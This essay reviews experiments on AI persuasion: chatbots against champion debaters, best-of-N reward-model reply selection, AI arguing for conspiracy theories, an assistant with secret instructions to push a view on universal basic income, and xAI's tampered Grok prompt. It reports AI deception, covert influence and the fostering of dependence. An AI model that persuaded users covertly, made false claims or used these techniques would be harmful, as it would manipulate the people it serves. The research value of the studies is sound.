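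When slowing down the AI, the researchers could easily delay its replies, with a target of 92 seconds on average, but controlling their length was harder because models are bad at writing to an exact length. The researchers therefore adjusted the requested length every day so that the average over the whole experiment would meet the target. For example, if the target is 51 words and a model's messages have averaged 60 halfway through, the second half must average (51 − 0.5 × 60) ÷ 0.5 = 42 words, so the researchers ask for 42. The slowed AI averaged 55 words and 92 seconds, close to the coached debaters' 59 words and 110 seconds.

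At that pace, the AI was no longer more persuasive than the coached debaters. The slowed AI scored 4.2 points below the unrestricted AI in persuasiveness, almost exactly as far below it as the debaters did. Participants also found the slowed AI more human-like, so the unrestricted AI's advantage did not come from seeming human.

Word for word, then, the AI was no more persuasive than a well-trained human. It won by saying more in the same conversation, and the number of factual claims it made, accurate or not, seems to explain most of its lead. The advantage is still real, because an AI is free to write quickly in a text chat. But these conversations showed no sign of the uncanny insight into people that the strong version of the social hacking worry involves.

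The slowed AI may also have performed below its best. It still had instructions to persuade by giving information, which is hard to do in 51 words, and another approach might suit short messages better. In Salvi and colleagues' debates, GPT-4 was at least as persuasive as amateurs while writing one or two sentences at a time.

Speech might change the result more than coaching did. A coached debater who produces 59 words every 110 seconds writes about 32 words a minute, including time to read and think. People talk at around 150 words a minute, and a listener can't take in an AI's speech much faster than that. A spoken debate would therefore remove much of the AI's advantage in number of words. It would also add tone of voice and, face to face, the other skills a good canvasser uses on a doorstep. The canvassers in Hackenburg and colleagues' study had years of practice but had to type, and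 the AI led them by slightly more than it led the tournament winners. The canvassers' experience may not have helped them much in a chat window.

### What remained months later

People who have just talked with a persuader for a quarter of an hour may agree with it out of politeness, or because they think the researchers want them to. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues contacted the participants again, and 2,782 people from the attitude experiments re-rated the same policies five to ten months after their conversations (about ten months for most).

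| | Effect right after the conversation | Effect 5 to 10 months later | Plausible range for the later effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 12.9 points | 1.9 points | 0.4 to 3.3 |
| Human persuaders | 7.3 points | 0.4 points | −1.1 to 1.9 |

About six-sevenths of the AI's effect had disappeared. The rest was small but unlikely to be due to chance, and hard to attribute to politeness after so long. The human persuaders' effect was too small to detect, and the AI's lead over them had shrunk to 1.5 points.

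The AI kept at least as large a share of its effect over time as the human persuaders did. There was good reason to expect the AI's effect to fade faster. Psychologists have found that attitudes tend not to last when people change them without thinking the arguments through, and someone facing 300 words at once has little chance to think of replies.

An effect of 1.9 points would disappoint a government that wanted to turn public opinion around, but it came from one conversation most of a year earlier. It is also larger than the immediate effect of the presidential advertisements that Coppock and colleagues tested, which moved voting intentions by 0.7 points, though votes are harder to move than opinions on a policy.

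### Chatbots against campaign advertisements

Campaigns mostly reach voters through advertisements and rarely through champion debaters, so a campaign deciding whether to use AI would want to compare a chatbot with advertisements. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025) made that comparison with an earlier Claude model and found no significant difference.

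Some of the same researchers repeated the earlier study with newer models. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) tested seven models in two experiments on 19,145 people. In the first, in August 2025, they tried to persuade people that illegal immigrants should be eligible for the lower college fees state residents pay, or that the federal minimum wage should not rise to $15 an hour. The table gives the increase in the share of people who took the persuader's side, compared with people who saw nothing political.

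| Issue | Campaign advertisement | Average of four chatbots |
|---|---|---|
| College fees for illegal immigrants | 13.5 points | 20.3 points |
| Minimum wage | 5.9 points | 13.6 points |

The immigration result is more reliable than the minimum wage result because participants watched a real advertisement in the same experiment. In the minimum wage test, participants saw a blank page instead of the video because of a technical fault, so the researchers used an estimate from their earlier study and adjusted it for differences between the two studies' participants.

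The second experiment, in November 2025, tested newer models but did not compare them with an advertisement. Anthropic's Claude was the most persuasive in both experiments and xAI's Grok was generally the least. The chatbots were also more persuasive arguing the liberal side than the conservative side. Chen and colleagues couldn't tell whether this difference came from the models, the two issues or the kind of people who join Prolific.

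The chatbots said much more than the advertisements did. A typical chatbot wrote more than 600 words over seven turns, while the advertisements lasted 30 to 60 seconds, and a person speaks about 150 words in a minute. The chatbots may have won because they said several times as much, which is also why AI beat the debaters. Their advantage would still be useful to a campaign, provided that voters were willing to read that much.

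A single video advertisement raised support for cheaper college fees for immigrants by 13.5 points, about twenty times the effect that Coppock and colleagues found for presidential advertisements on voting intentions. The most likely reason is that most people have thought much less about these fees than about whom they want as president. Large effects in such experiments may therefore partly reflect the choice of topic.

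### How far the results reach

All the participants in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments were volunteers paid about £12 an hour. Simon (2026) argues in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* that getting people's attention is harder than persuading them.

Paying the audience should raise the scores of human and AI persuaders alike, but it may have helped the AI more and so exaggerated its lead. Paid participants will probably read a 294-word message to the end, but unpaid readers may stop early. A persuader whose advantage comes from saying more would then lose much of that advantage. AI led in 45 of the 49 subgroups the researchers examined, but every subgroup consisted of people who had agreed to take part.

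There is a little evidence from people who weren't being paid. *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings* (Linch 2026), written for the research organisation Forethought, describes a covert experiment by researchers in Zurich on ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where users invite others to argue them out of an opinion. Accounts running OpenAI's GPT-4o changed minds more successfully than about 98% of the forum's users. In an earlier test by OpenAI, raters had put the same model's arguments at about the 78th percentile. The Zurich accounts lied freely about who they were, and one posed as a rape victim. People go to that forum to have their minds changed, so the result is weak evidence about people who don't, but it suggests that AI's advantage over ordinary persuaders doesn't depend on paying the audience.

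Results also depend on the issues tested. Argyle says that party loyalty, vote choice and prejudice against other groups are often much harder to shift than views on a specific policy. In one of the studies she discussed, chatbots moved opinions of candidates by several points less than opinions on issues, and they had the least effect in the polarised United States. Nobody has tested whether AI persuades better than experts when the subject is a person's religion, marriage or loyalty to an employer. In many of the more frightening scenarios, a persuader would have to overcome commitments of this kind.

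The study also may not have included the best human persuaders, so *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Karthik Tadepalli, 2026) goes a little too far in concluding from it that "the best AIs now out-persuade the best humans we can find." World-class debaters practise winning over judges, which is different from changing a stranger's own opinion, and nineteen canvassers from one firm are unlikely to include the best in the world. Hackenburg and colleagues accept that experienced salespeople, negotiators or politicians might do better. A friend might also do better, because every persuader in the study was a stranger to the person they were talking to.

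Linch's own estimate is much lower. He puts today's AI between the median person and the median professional, because he gives more weight to how little AI persuasion he sees in the world than to the experiments. His estimate does not contradict the experiments, because his definition of persuasion includes building relationships, hijacking attention and inventing new religions. An AI could be worse than a professional at most of those and still beat one in a typed argument about policy.

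The experiments establish the weakest of the three claims people make about superhuman persuasion, which is that AI can persuade better than the average person, at least in text. They also support the claim that AI can persuade better than the best people, but only in short typed conversations between strangers about policy. Within those limits the result is strong, because the AI beat every group of experts the researchers recruited, even after the experts had been given most of the advantages they could reasonably ask for.

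The experiments don't support the claim that an AI could talk anyone into anything. An average shift of about 13 points out of 100, most of which fades within a year, is far from control over a person. The experiments do weaken one argument that such an AI is impossible, because they show that people can be persuaded more than the best human persuaders had managed, at least in this medium. But the AI outdid those persuaders by writing faster, and a reader can absorb only so many words. How much more persuasive a superintelligence could be would depend on whether it could also choose its words better than an expert, which the AI of 2026 could not do when limited to human speed.

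## Whether AI persuades by informing people or by exploiting them

AI beat champion debaters largely by making more factual claims than they could type, and it isn't obvious that this counts as hacking. If a chatbot changes a voter's mind about a proposed tax by telling her twenty true and relevant things, it has informed her. But if it made up half of them and she changed her mind just as much, it exploited the fact that nobody can check twenty claims during a ten-minute conversation. Whether "social hacking" is a good name for AI persuasion therefore depends on whether people respond to the truth of an AI's claims or mostly to their number.

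### What makes a model more persuasive

The largest body of evidence comes from *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, December 2025). In three experiments, 19 language models argued for positions on 707 political issues in conversations with 76,977 adults in the UK. The conversations averaged seven turns and nine minutes. The researchers varied the model, its training, its instructions and the information it had about the person. They also used AI to pick out and check 466,769 factual claims. On a sample of messages, the AI's accuracy ratings agreed closely with those of professional fact-checkers.

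Post-training, the training a model gets after it has learned to predict text, raised persuasiveness by up to 51%, and better instructions raised it by up to 27%. Model size and personalisation had smaller effects.

| What the researchers compared | Gain in persuasive effect | Effect without it |
|---|---|---|
| A model built with ten times as much computation (estimate) | 1.6 points | 10.6 points |
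| A newer version of GPT-4o, the same size but with different post-training | 3.5 points | 8.6 points |
| Training for persuasion, on freely available models | 2.3 points | 7.3 points |
| Training for persuasion, on leading commercial models | 0.6 points | 9.8 points |
| An instruction to rely on facts and evidence | 2.3 points | 8.3 points |
| Information about the person | 0.4 points | 8.5 points |

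The two versions of GPT-4o came out about seven months apart. OpenAI hasn't disclosed what it changed between them. It may not have been trying to make the model more persuasive, so a company could apparently make its chatbot noticeably better at changing minds by accident.

If the trend for size continued, a model built with a million times as much computation would gain about 9.5 points, although a superintelligence might not follow that trend.

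The researchers told the models to use one of eight strategies, including telling stories, appealing to the listener's moral values, and "deep canvassing", which means drawing out a person's views at length before arguing. Telling the model to supply facts and evidence worked best, which counts somewhat against the view that AI persuades by clever psychology. Moral appeals and deep canvassing did worse than simply telling the model to be as persuasive as it could.

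Personalisation made the models little more persuasive, although it features in many fears about AI and was supposedly behind Cambridge Analytica's success. The researchers gave models the person's starting opinion and reasons for it, trained models on conversations that included details such as age and party, and used those details to choose between possible replies. None of these three methods increased persuasion by more than one point. *Personalized to Persuade* (2026) reports an experiment in which 407 people decided whether to approve a budget. An AI gave everyone the same counterarguments, and it was most persuasive when it was neutral and didn't tailor its explanations to each person.

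One possible reason is that people mostly respond to the same arguments. Another is that they respond to different ones, as the participants in Pohl and colleagues' Reddit experiment did, but today's models can't tell from a few personal details which arguments will persuade whom. A future AI might be able to. The untailored models could also read and reply to what each person typed, so these experiments measure only what extra information adds. They also cover single conversations, not weeks of use in which an AI learns more about someone.

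### How researchers train a model to persuade

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues first tried having models imitate success. They trained them on about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations from an earlier experiment, which produced no detectable gain. A reward model, which predicts how far a person's opinion will move, did much better. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues used it as follows:

1. They collected 56,283 conversations in which an AI had tried to persuade someone, along with how that person's opinion had changed.
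2. They trained a copy of GPT-4o to read a conversation up to any given point and predict how persuasive it would turn out to be.
3. In each new conversation, the persuading model wrote 12 possible replies to every message the person sent, or 20 in a later experiment.
4. The reward model scored all of them, and the person saw only the one with the highest score.

Suppose someone objects that a road toll would hurt poor drivers. The system drafts one reply that expresses sympathy, another that asks a question, and another that gives figures on how many poor households own a car. If the reward model predicts that the figures will shift the person's opinion the most, the system sends that reply.

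The gain comes from discarding the persuading model's weaker drafts, and the model itself doesn't change. If the drafts' persuasiveness follows a bell curve, the best of 12 is typically about 1.6 standard deviations above average and the best of 20 about 1.9, so extra drafts soon add little. The gain also depends on how much the drafts differ in persuasiveness and how accurately the reward model ranks them. This may be why the method did so little for commercial models, whose drafts were probably more alike.

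The method helped weak models most. It raised the persuasive effect of Llama 3.1 8B, a small model that anyone can download, from about 6 points to about 9, level with the 2024 version of GPT-4o. A determined group with thousands of conversations to train on could therefore build a model about that persuasive, even if companies put safeguards on their best models.

This is also evidence that developers can train models for persuasion, which sceptics had doubted, although nobody has shown that the extra 2.3 points last.

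### Why more claims persuade more people

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues found that claim density, the number of checkable claims a persuader makes in a conversation, accounted for 44% of the differences in persuasion between all the conditions they tested, and 75% among commercial models. Across the eight strategies, each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. When told to use facts, the newer GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation, compared with fewer than 10 under other instructions.

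The contest with human experts supports the same conclusion. The AI made about 37 claims per conversation when unrestricted, but only about 12 when Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues slowed it to human speed. Slowing it lowered people's ratings of how strong its arguments were and how much they had learned by about 12 points each, but lowered their ratings of how well it understood them by only about 7. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in average persuasive effect and was a better predictor than the number of words.

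Claim density only partly explains persuasiveness. With the reward model, the freely available models made only about 1.2 more claims per conversation. At 0.3 points each, those claims would account for less than a fifth of the 2.3-point gain, so the reward model must also have been selecting better replies in some other way. Coaching raised the debaters' count from about 3 claims to about 4.6, and the slowed AI made more than twice as many claims as the coached debaters without being any more persuasive. Each claim seems to have been more persuasive when a debater made it, perhaps because debaters chose their points more carefully.

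Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues offer three possible explanations for why more claims persuade more people, and say that their data can't decide between them:

- Each extra claim may add a little to the strength of the case.
- A longer list may be more likely to include the one argument that matters to a particular listener.
- People may treat the number of arguments as a sign that the case is strong, without weighing them individually.

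In the last case, the AI would be exploiting a mental shortcut, and "hacking" would be a fair word for it. Otherwise, listeners are at least thinking about what they hear. Researchers could test for the shortcut by adding true but irrelevant claims to an AI's argument, which should make it more persuasive only if people are responding to the number of claims.

Chatbots also seem to be making more claims per message. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), a chatbot given the same persuasion instructions as in the 2025 study made about two claims per message, nearly three times the earlier average. The most likely reason is that the model was newer, though the comparison wasn't controlled.

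### Whether the claims have to be true

About 81% of the claims in the 2025 study were more accurate than not, but most of the changes that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate. When researchers told the newer GPT-4o to rely on facts, the share of its claims that were accurate fell from 78% to 62%. The newer version was also about 13 percentage points less accurate than the older one. Selecting replies with a reward model lowered the freely available models' accuracy by only about two points.

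The researchers estimated how persuasive an AI would be if it combined the most persuasive model, training, instructions and personalisation. It would move people by 15.9 points on average, and those who initially disagreed by 26.1 points. It would make 22.5 claims per conversation, 30% of them inaccurate, compared with study averages of 5.6 claims and 16%. That is about seven inaccurate claims instead of one, and about sixteen accurate ones instead of five.

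False claims do not appear to make AI more persuasive. When the researchers told one model to make up information, it made more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive. Inaccurate claims also did not predict greater persuasion once the researchers accounted for the total number of claims. *How do AI models persuade?*, by the AI Security Institute, suggests that a model told to give many facts may run out of reliable ones and then use weaker material, so the inaccuracy would be a side effect of making so many claims.

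Listeners don't seem to penalise inaccurate claims. In the contest with human experts, the total number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasion, while the number of accurate claims accounted for 75%. If people had discounted the inaccurate claims, leaving them out should have improved the prediction. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate was also barely correlated with listeners feeling that their partner had "lied or made things up" (0.05, where 0 is no correlation and 1 is a perfect one). People who heard more inaccurate claims felt they had learned just as much.

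These are correlations, and an inaccurate claim may be a slightly wrong figure that barely weakens the argument. A stronger test is to tell an AI to argue for something false and see whether it is less persuasive, as researchers have done with conspiracy theories.

### Talking people out of conspiracy theories, and into them

In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024), 2,190 conspiracy believers discussed their theory with GPT-4 Turbo, which argued against it using evidence. Their belief fell by about 20% on average, and the effect was still there two months later. Psychologists had long suspected that facts would do little to change such people's minds, because at some level they want to believe. *Dialogues with Large Language Models reduce conspiracy beliefs* reports an experiment with 955 people in which such conversations worked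 even when people took the AI for a human, so the effect doesn't depend on special trust in machines.

*Just the Facts* (2026) reports a test of which part of these conversations lowers belief. When researchers told the AI to persuade without evidence or reasoned counterarguments, belief fell by only 3.8 points out of 100. When they told it to provide facts without trying to persuade, belief fell by 11.6 points, about as much as in the standard conversation. This is better evidence for the importance of facts than a correlation would be, because the researchers changed only the instructions.

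The same experiment offers less support for the idea that more facts always make the AI more persuasive. Asking the AI to be brief halved the length of its replies and cut its claims by about a third, to 17.7 per conversation, without detectably reducing its effect. But at 0.3 points per claim, losing about nine claims would reduce the effect by less than three points, a difference the experiment probably couldn't have detected.

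Conversation can also persuade people more than the facts alone. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (Costello, Rabb and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments run within days of the attempt to assassinate Donald Trump in July 2024 and the murder of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. Talking with an AI reduced people's belief in their own conspiracy theory by about 7 points in each case, which was 5.6 and 6.5 points more, respectively, than reading a list of the known facts. After the Trump shooting, when almost nothing was known about the gunman, the AI relied less on evidence and more on asking questions and urging people to wait for reliable information. The effect was smaller than in the work on older conspiracy theories, but it shows that an AI can change minds without many facts.

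All of these experiments used AI to correct mistakes. In MIT Sloan's account of the 2024 study, the researchers warned that the technology might also convince people of conspiracy theories. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) showed that it could. In four experiments, 3,996 Americans each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and an AI then argued for or against it. An automated fact-check rated about nine in ten of the theories false.

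| Model | Change in belief when it argued for the theory | Change when it argued against | False claims when arguing for |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with its safeguards removed | +13.6 points | −12.1 points | 27% |
| Standard GPT-4o | +11.9 points | −12.9 points | 23% |
| Standard GPT-4o, told to use only accurate claims | +4.6 points | −11.0 points | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 points | −17.1 points | 41% |
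| Grok 4 | +20.9 points | −18.5 points | 82% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 points | −25.3 points | 89% |

GPT-4o talked people into conspiracy theories about as well as it talked them out of them, unless it had to stick to accurate claims. People rated its arguments as stronger when it argued for the theory. Claude made false claims about half as often as Grok and Gemini and was at least as convincing, which again suggests that making more false claims doesn't make a model more persuasive. A seventh model, OpenAI's GPT-5.2, mostly argued against the theory despite being told to promote it, so belief fell by 14 points.

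The instruction to be accurate reduced GPT-4o's ability to mislead people by about two thirds and had little effect on its ability to correct them. Part of the reason is that in about 15% of conversations the model didn't argue for the conspiracy theory, and often argued against it instead. But it was also less convincing when it did argue for the theory. True claims support true conclusions better than they support false ones, so an honest persuader has an advantage when it is right.

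Accuracy alone did not make the AI harmless, though, as belief in the theories still rose by 4.6 points. In the first two experiments, even the most accurate quarter of the conversations raised belief by more than 10 points. The AI could mislead people with true statements by choosing suggestive ones and leaving out context. For example, someone may come to think that aircraft trails are a plot after hearing only true statements, such as that the US government once lied about a medical experiment, that it has funded research into changing the weather, and that aircraft leave trails in the sky.

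There are reasons not to read too much into the rise in belief. The participants had chosen theories they already half believed, so the experiments don't show that an AI could convert a firm sceptic. Large changes were also more often towards the truth. In the first experiment, 16% of people moved at least 40 points away from the theory, while only 7% moved that far towards it. When another AI then corrected the false claims, belief fell below where it had started, although outside an experiment nobody arranges for a correction as soon as the conversation ends. The conversations in favour of conspiracy theories made people only slightly more willing, if at all, to share posts supporting one, whereas the conversations against them made people much less willing.

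### The hopeful reading

The psychologist Tom Stafford, in *Language models are persuasive*, thinks the evidence on facts is good news. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. AI persuades mainly by giving evidence and arguments, just as people do. It has found no "Words of Power" that unlock a listener's mind.
2. People who learn that a source is unreliable stop trusting it, and it then loses its power to persuade.
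3. Evidence is easier to find for true claims than for false ones, and fact-checkers, journalists and ordinary conversation help to expose the false ones.
4. Therefore AI may persuade people of falsehoods for a time, but in the long run the advantage lies with the truth.

He compares AI to books, which people have been able to fill with lies for centuries, yet nobody thinks a book can convince every reader of any claim. He acknowledges the inaccurate claims in the 2025 study, and says that a model that chooses words for how they sound, regardless of whether they are true, fits the philosophical definition of bullshit. He expects people to learn to distrust such models.

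The first step is well supported for today's models, and it counts against the strongest version of the hacking analogy, since nobody in these experiments found an input that worked like an exploit. But a claim only has to look like evidence to persuade someone. A listener who can't tell accurate claims from inaccurate ones could be persuaded of any conclusion for which an AI can produce enough plausible material.

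The argument depends most on the second step, which *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested directly. American students answered puzzles in subjects such as physics and probability, then discussed five of them with an AI that argued for either the right or the wrong answer. In one experiment, the AI was right in all of the first four conversations for some students and wrong in all four for others. In the fifth, it always argued against a correct answer that students had been, on average, about 95% sure of.

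| | Persuaded by an AI that had been right four times | Persuaded by an AI that had been wrong four times |
|---|---|---|
| Students who learned the correct answer after each conversation | 67% | 21% |
| Students who did not | 38% | 48% |

Stafford is right about the students who found out the correct answers, because they quickly learned to ignore the unreliable AI. The students who didn't find out learned nothing from four pieces of bad advice, and the ten-point difference between their two groups could easily be due to chance. In the top row, the AI with a perfect record talked two thirds of the students out of something they knew, as we would expect from the story of the politician and her trusted adviser.

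Students have little at stake in a physics puzzle, so these percentages would probably be much lower for a belief that someone cared about. Knowledge still offered some protection. In the first conversation, before the AI had any record, true arguments persuaded students who felt sure of their answers 84% of the time, compared with 57% for false ones. When students were unsure, true arguments persuaded them no more often than false ones.

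Stafford's optimism is therefore more justified when people soon find out that they were misled. Someone who follows a chatbot's bad recipe finds out when they eat the meal, but a voter who hears a chatbot's inaccurate claims about immigration and crime may never find out, and may go on trusting it. A chatbot's claims are also harder to correct than a book's, because the chatbot makes them in private, whereas a reviewer can read the same book as everyone else.

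## Whether influence builds up over weeks of ordinary use

On 14 May 2025, a baseball podcast's account asked Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, for a Baltimore Orioles player's statistics. According to 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025), Grok answered and then wrote at length about attacks on white farmers in South Africa. For a few hours, it kept bringing up a supposed "white genocide" there when users of X, Musk's social network, asked about other things.

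xAI said that someone had made an unauthorised change to Grok's system prompt, the hidden instructions that a company adds to every conversation, at about 3:15 that morning. The change told Grok to give a particular response on a political topic. In Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025), xAI says that whoever did it got around the company's review process. Grok told one user that its creators had instructed it to address the subject, according to SpaceDaily, but chatbots often invent explanations for their own behaviour, so this is weak evidence about who gave the order. xAI promised to publish Grok's system prompts and set up a team to monitor it around the clock.

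One change to a hidden instruction was therefore enough to make a chatbot push a topic on a large audience. Users noticed the same day because Grok raised the topic where it didn't belong. A company that wanted to influence its users would presumably be more subtle, and could keep going for months. People who worry about AI expect that kind of influence to grow as users come to trust a chatbot and hear the same point from it repeatedly. Sceptics expect it to stay small because people mostly ask chatbots about things like recipes and code, which give the chatbot few chances to bring up politics.

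### An assistant with a hidden aim

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested these expectations on people in everyday life. They emailed nearly five million registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota, inviting them to use an AI assistant built for the study that could search the web, read files and speak. People who already used another chatbot could bring a summary of their preferences. For the first four weeks, the researchers paid participants to do tasks such as planning a trip, to get them used to the assistant. Their average trust in it rose slightly, from 3.27 to 3.42 on a five-point scale.

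In August 2026, the researchers randomly divided 3,160 people into three groups:

- For eight weeks, 1,422 people used an assistant with secret instructions to argue against their existing view of universal basic income, a regular cash payment to everyone with no conditions attached.
- Another 1,106 people used the same assistant without those instructions.
- The remaining 632 also used the ordinary assistant, but at the end they had one conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

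The assistant had secret instructions to wait until a conversation touched on a topic such as jobs, taxes or automation, and then to slip in one or two sentences for its side, at most once per conversation. For example, someone who asked how to budget after losing a job might get the usual advice, followed by a remark that a basic income would make such shocks easier to survive. A second AI model deleted closing paragraphs in which the remark seemed forced.

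Velez and colleagues chose basic income to give the assistant a good chance of influencing people. It is relevant to many everyday questions about work and money, and American politicians rarely discuss it, so people's opinions are less fixed. The researchers also paid participants $4 for each week in which they had at least ten conversations. After five weeks, only a third of the covert group had had a conversation that mentioned basic income, so the researchers added an economics story to everyone's daily news digest and suggested economic questions on the home page. By the end, 60% had had such a conversation, but basic income came up in only about 3.4% of the group's conversations.

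| | Eight weeks of covert argument | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Change in attitude to basic income | 0.034 standard deviations | 0.36 standard deviations |
| The same change on a five-point scale | 0.05 points | 0.49 points |
| Change in support for paying every adult $1,500 a month | 1 percentage point | 21 percentage points |
| Typical number of words about basic income in a persuasive conversation | 54 | 212 |
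| Increase in feeling that the AI was "trying to persuade" | 0.13 standard deviations | 1.55 standard deviations |

An effect of 0.034 standard deviations would move a person from the middle of the comparison group to above about 51% of it, and an effect of 0.36 would move them above about 64%. The covert effect was barely distinguishable from chance, and the one-point change in support for the monthly payment wasn't distinguishable from chance.

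The researchers also asked one of the basic income questions every week and found no sign that the effect was growing. These weekly surveys were too imprecise to detect a slow rise to 0.034, but they would have detected it if eight weeks of repetition had produced an effect close to that of the open conversation.

Users of the persuasive assistant were slightly more likely than users of the ordinary one to say that their assistant seemed biased and was trying to persuade them. They trusted and used it about as much, but were slightly less willing to recommend it or keep using it. Velez and colleagues conclude that a company would struggle to persuade people both effectively and secretly, because arguing harder or more often would make users more suspicious. However, the consent form had warned participants that they might see persuasive information, so they may have been more alert than ordinary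 users. A company with few competitors might also be willing to annoy its users a little.

### Why the covert arguments did so little

The sceptics were right that openings would be rare, but this explains only part of the result. Among people who answered the final survey, being in the covert group raised the chance of having heard the assistant argue its assigned side by 51 percentage points. (The 60% above is higher because it includes conversations that mentioned basic income without arguing that side.) Velez and colleagues estimate that hearing the argument moved people by 0.068 standard deviations. The effect on the whole group is the share of people whom the instructions exposed to the argument multiplied by the effect on those people:

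0.51 × 0.068 ≈ 0.035

This necessarily matches the measured effect of 0.034, apart from rounding, because the researchers obtained 0.068 by dividing that effect by the exposure. To do this, they had to assume that the secret instructions had no effect on anyone who didn't hear the argument.

If rarity had been the only problem, each person who heard the covert argument would have moved as far as the people who had the open conversation, and the effect on the whole group would have been 0.51 × 0.36, or about 0.18 standard deviations. The real effect was about a fifth of that. So rarity roughly halved the assistant's influence, and the weakness of the argument when people did hear it cut the remainder by about four fifths.

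One likely reason for this weakness is that a remark of one or two sentences can hold only a couple of factual claims, and AI seems to persuade largely by making many. The user is also thinking about something else, and may never respond to the remark or raise an objection that the AI could have answered in a longer conversation.

Timing also matters because the researchers measured the open conversation's effect as soon as it ended, whereas someone in the covert group might have last heard about basic income weeks before the survey. The next table divides people by how recently they had a conversation in which the assistant could have raised the topic.

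| Last opening before the final survey | People | Effect of being in the covert group |
|---|---|---|
| Same day | 289 | 0.12 standard deviations |
| Within 24 hours | 623 | 0.10 |
| Within 7 days | 1,834 | 0.06 |
| Everyone, with or without an opening | 2,566 | 0.03 |

These comparisons look more like an effect that fades within days than one that accumulates, but they are less reliable than the main result because use of the assistant just before the survey was not randomly assigned. Even in the 24-hour group, the estimated effect on people who had heard the argument was 0.14, about two fifths of the open conversation's effect.

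Open persuasion also fades. In the contest with human experts, about six sevenths of the AI's effect had disappeared five to ten months later. If the open conversation's effect shrank in the same proportion, it would fall to about 0.05 standard deviations, not far above the covert effect. Velez and colleagues planned another survey four weeks after the first but cancelled it because the covert effect was so small. As a result, nobody knows how long either effect lasted. A company could also renew a covert effect every week at almost no cost.

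In an earlier test on the same platform, the assistant persuaded people without revealing its aim when they were already discussing the subject, which suggests that secrecy wasn't why its covert effect on basic income was so small. During the four weeks before the main experiment, the researchers paid participants to discuss social media with the assistant, which had secret instructions either to argue that social media is good for mental health or to give a balanced account. The one-sided version moved opinions by 0.17 standard deviations, five times the covert effect on basic income. Three weeks later the difference was 0.10, and by the final survey, about nine weeks after the researchers removed the instructions, it was 0.03 and could have been due to chance.

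Velez and colleagues also looked for a cumulative effect by comparing people whose earlier conversations suggested they would give the assistant many openings with people likely to give it few. The top third had 1.87 persuasive conversations on average and the bottom third 0.78, yet the top third was no more persuaded. This is only weak evidence against a cumulative effect, because even if every persuasive conversation had added equally, the top third would have moved only about 0.03 standard deviations further than the bottom third, and the experiment was too small to detect such a difference reliably. It is also little evidence about the effect of an AI making the same point fifty times.

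The researchers think persuasion was probably easier in their study than it would be in real life, because the issue was obscure, they paid people to keep chatting, and they changed the platform to create more openings for persuasion. They would expect smaller effects on a polarised issue or in a prominent election. But the effects may also have been limited because their instructions were deliberately mild, they did not train the models to be more persuasive or steer them towards biased sources, and participants had used the assistant for only four weeks before it began to argue.

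Even if users trusted a chatbot completely, it would have few natural chances to talk about an election. Velez and colleagues cite Anthropic's analysis of US conversations with Claude in the last week of September 2026, just over a month before the midterm elections. About one in 200 conversations was about elections or voting, and in about one in 10,000 the user asked for a recommendation on how to vote.

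### When people seek the conversation out

People who turn to a chatbot for company or personal advice bring up personal matters themselves, so any influence the chatbot has on them doesn't depend on it steering the conversation there. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 2,028 British adults in which a third had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the past year, and 4% did so daily. Most of that third used general chatbots such as ChatGPT rather than companionship products.

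The same 2,028 people then had a conversation of five to ten minutes every weekday in a four-week randomised trial. The researchers adjusted the internal activity of an openly available model, Llama 3.1 70B, to make five versions that ranged from cold and formal to very warm. The warm versions joked, claimed to have feelings and tried to build a friendship.

At first, people found the warm versions 11 points out of 100 more engaging than the cold ones, but by the twentieth conversation this lead had shrunk to four points. The warm versions also produced more attachment. People using them were about six points sadder when conversations ended, a gap that grew over the month, and about six points more interested in having an AI companion in future. Moderate warmth had the strongest effects, while the warmest version put people off. Kirk and colleagues estimate that the typical model released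 in 2025 was a little less warm than the version that produced the most attachment.

About 23% of participants came to want the AI more while liking it less, which the researchers compare to the early stages of dependence. They estimate that for every 23 people given a warm version of the AI rather than a cold one, one more person showed this pattern. When people given the warm version also discussed emotional topics rather than politics, the estimate was one more for every 11. These numbers describe trends in questionnaire answers and shouldn't be taken as rates of addiction.

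The month of warm conversation did not measurably improve or harm people's emotional or social health compared with cold conversation. In a 21-day trial summarised in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), Rose Guingrich and Michael Graziano asked 183 people either to chat with an AI companion every day or to play word games. They found no overall effect on loneliness or relationships either. Four weeks after the trial ended, the word games had proved more habit-forming than the AI companion.

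Other evidence seems more alarming, but it doesn't separate cause from effect. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. Those who spent the most time on it ended up lonelier, more emotionally dependent on it and less sociable, even after the researchers adjusted for initial scores. But participants chose how long to chat, so loneliness may have led to heavy use instead of the other way round. The trial also had no group without a chatbot. Participants averaged only 5.3 minutes a day, so the trial provides little evidence about people who talk to a companion for hours.

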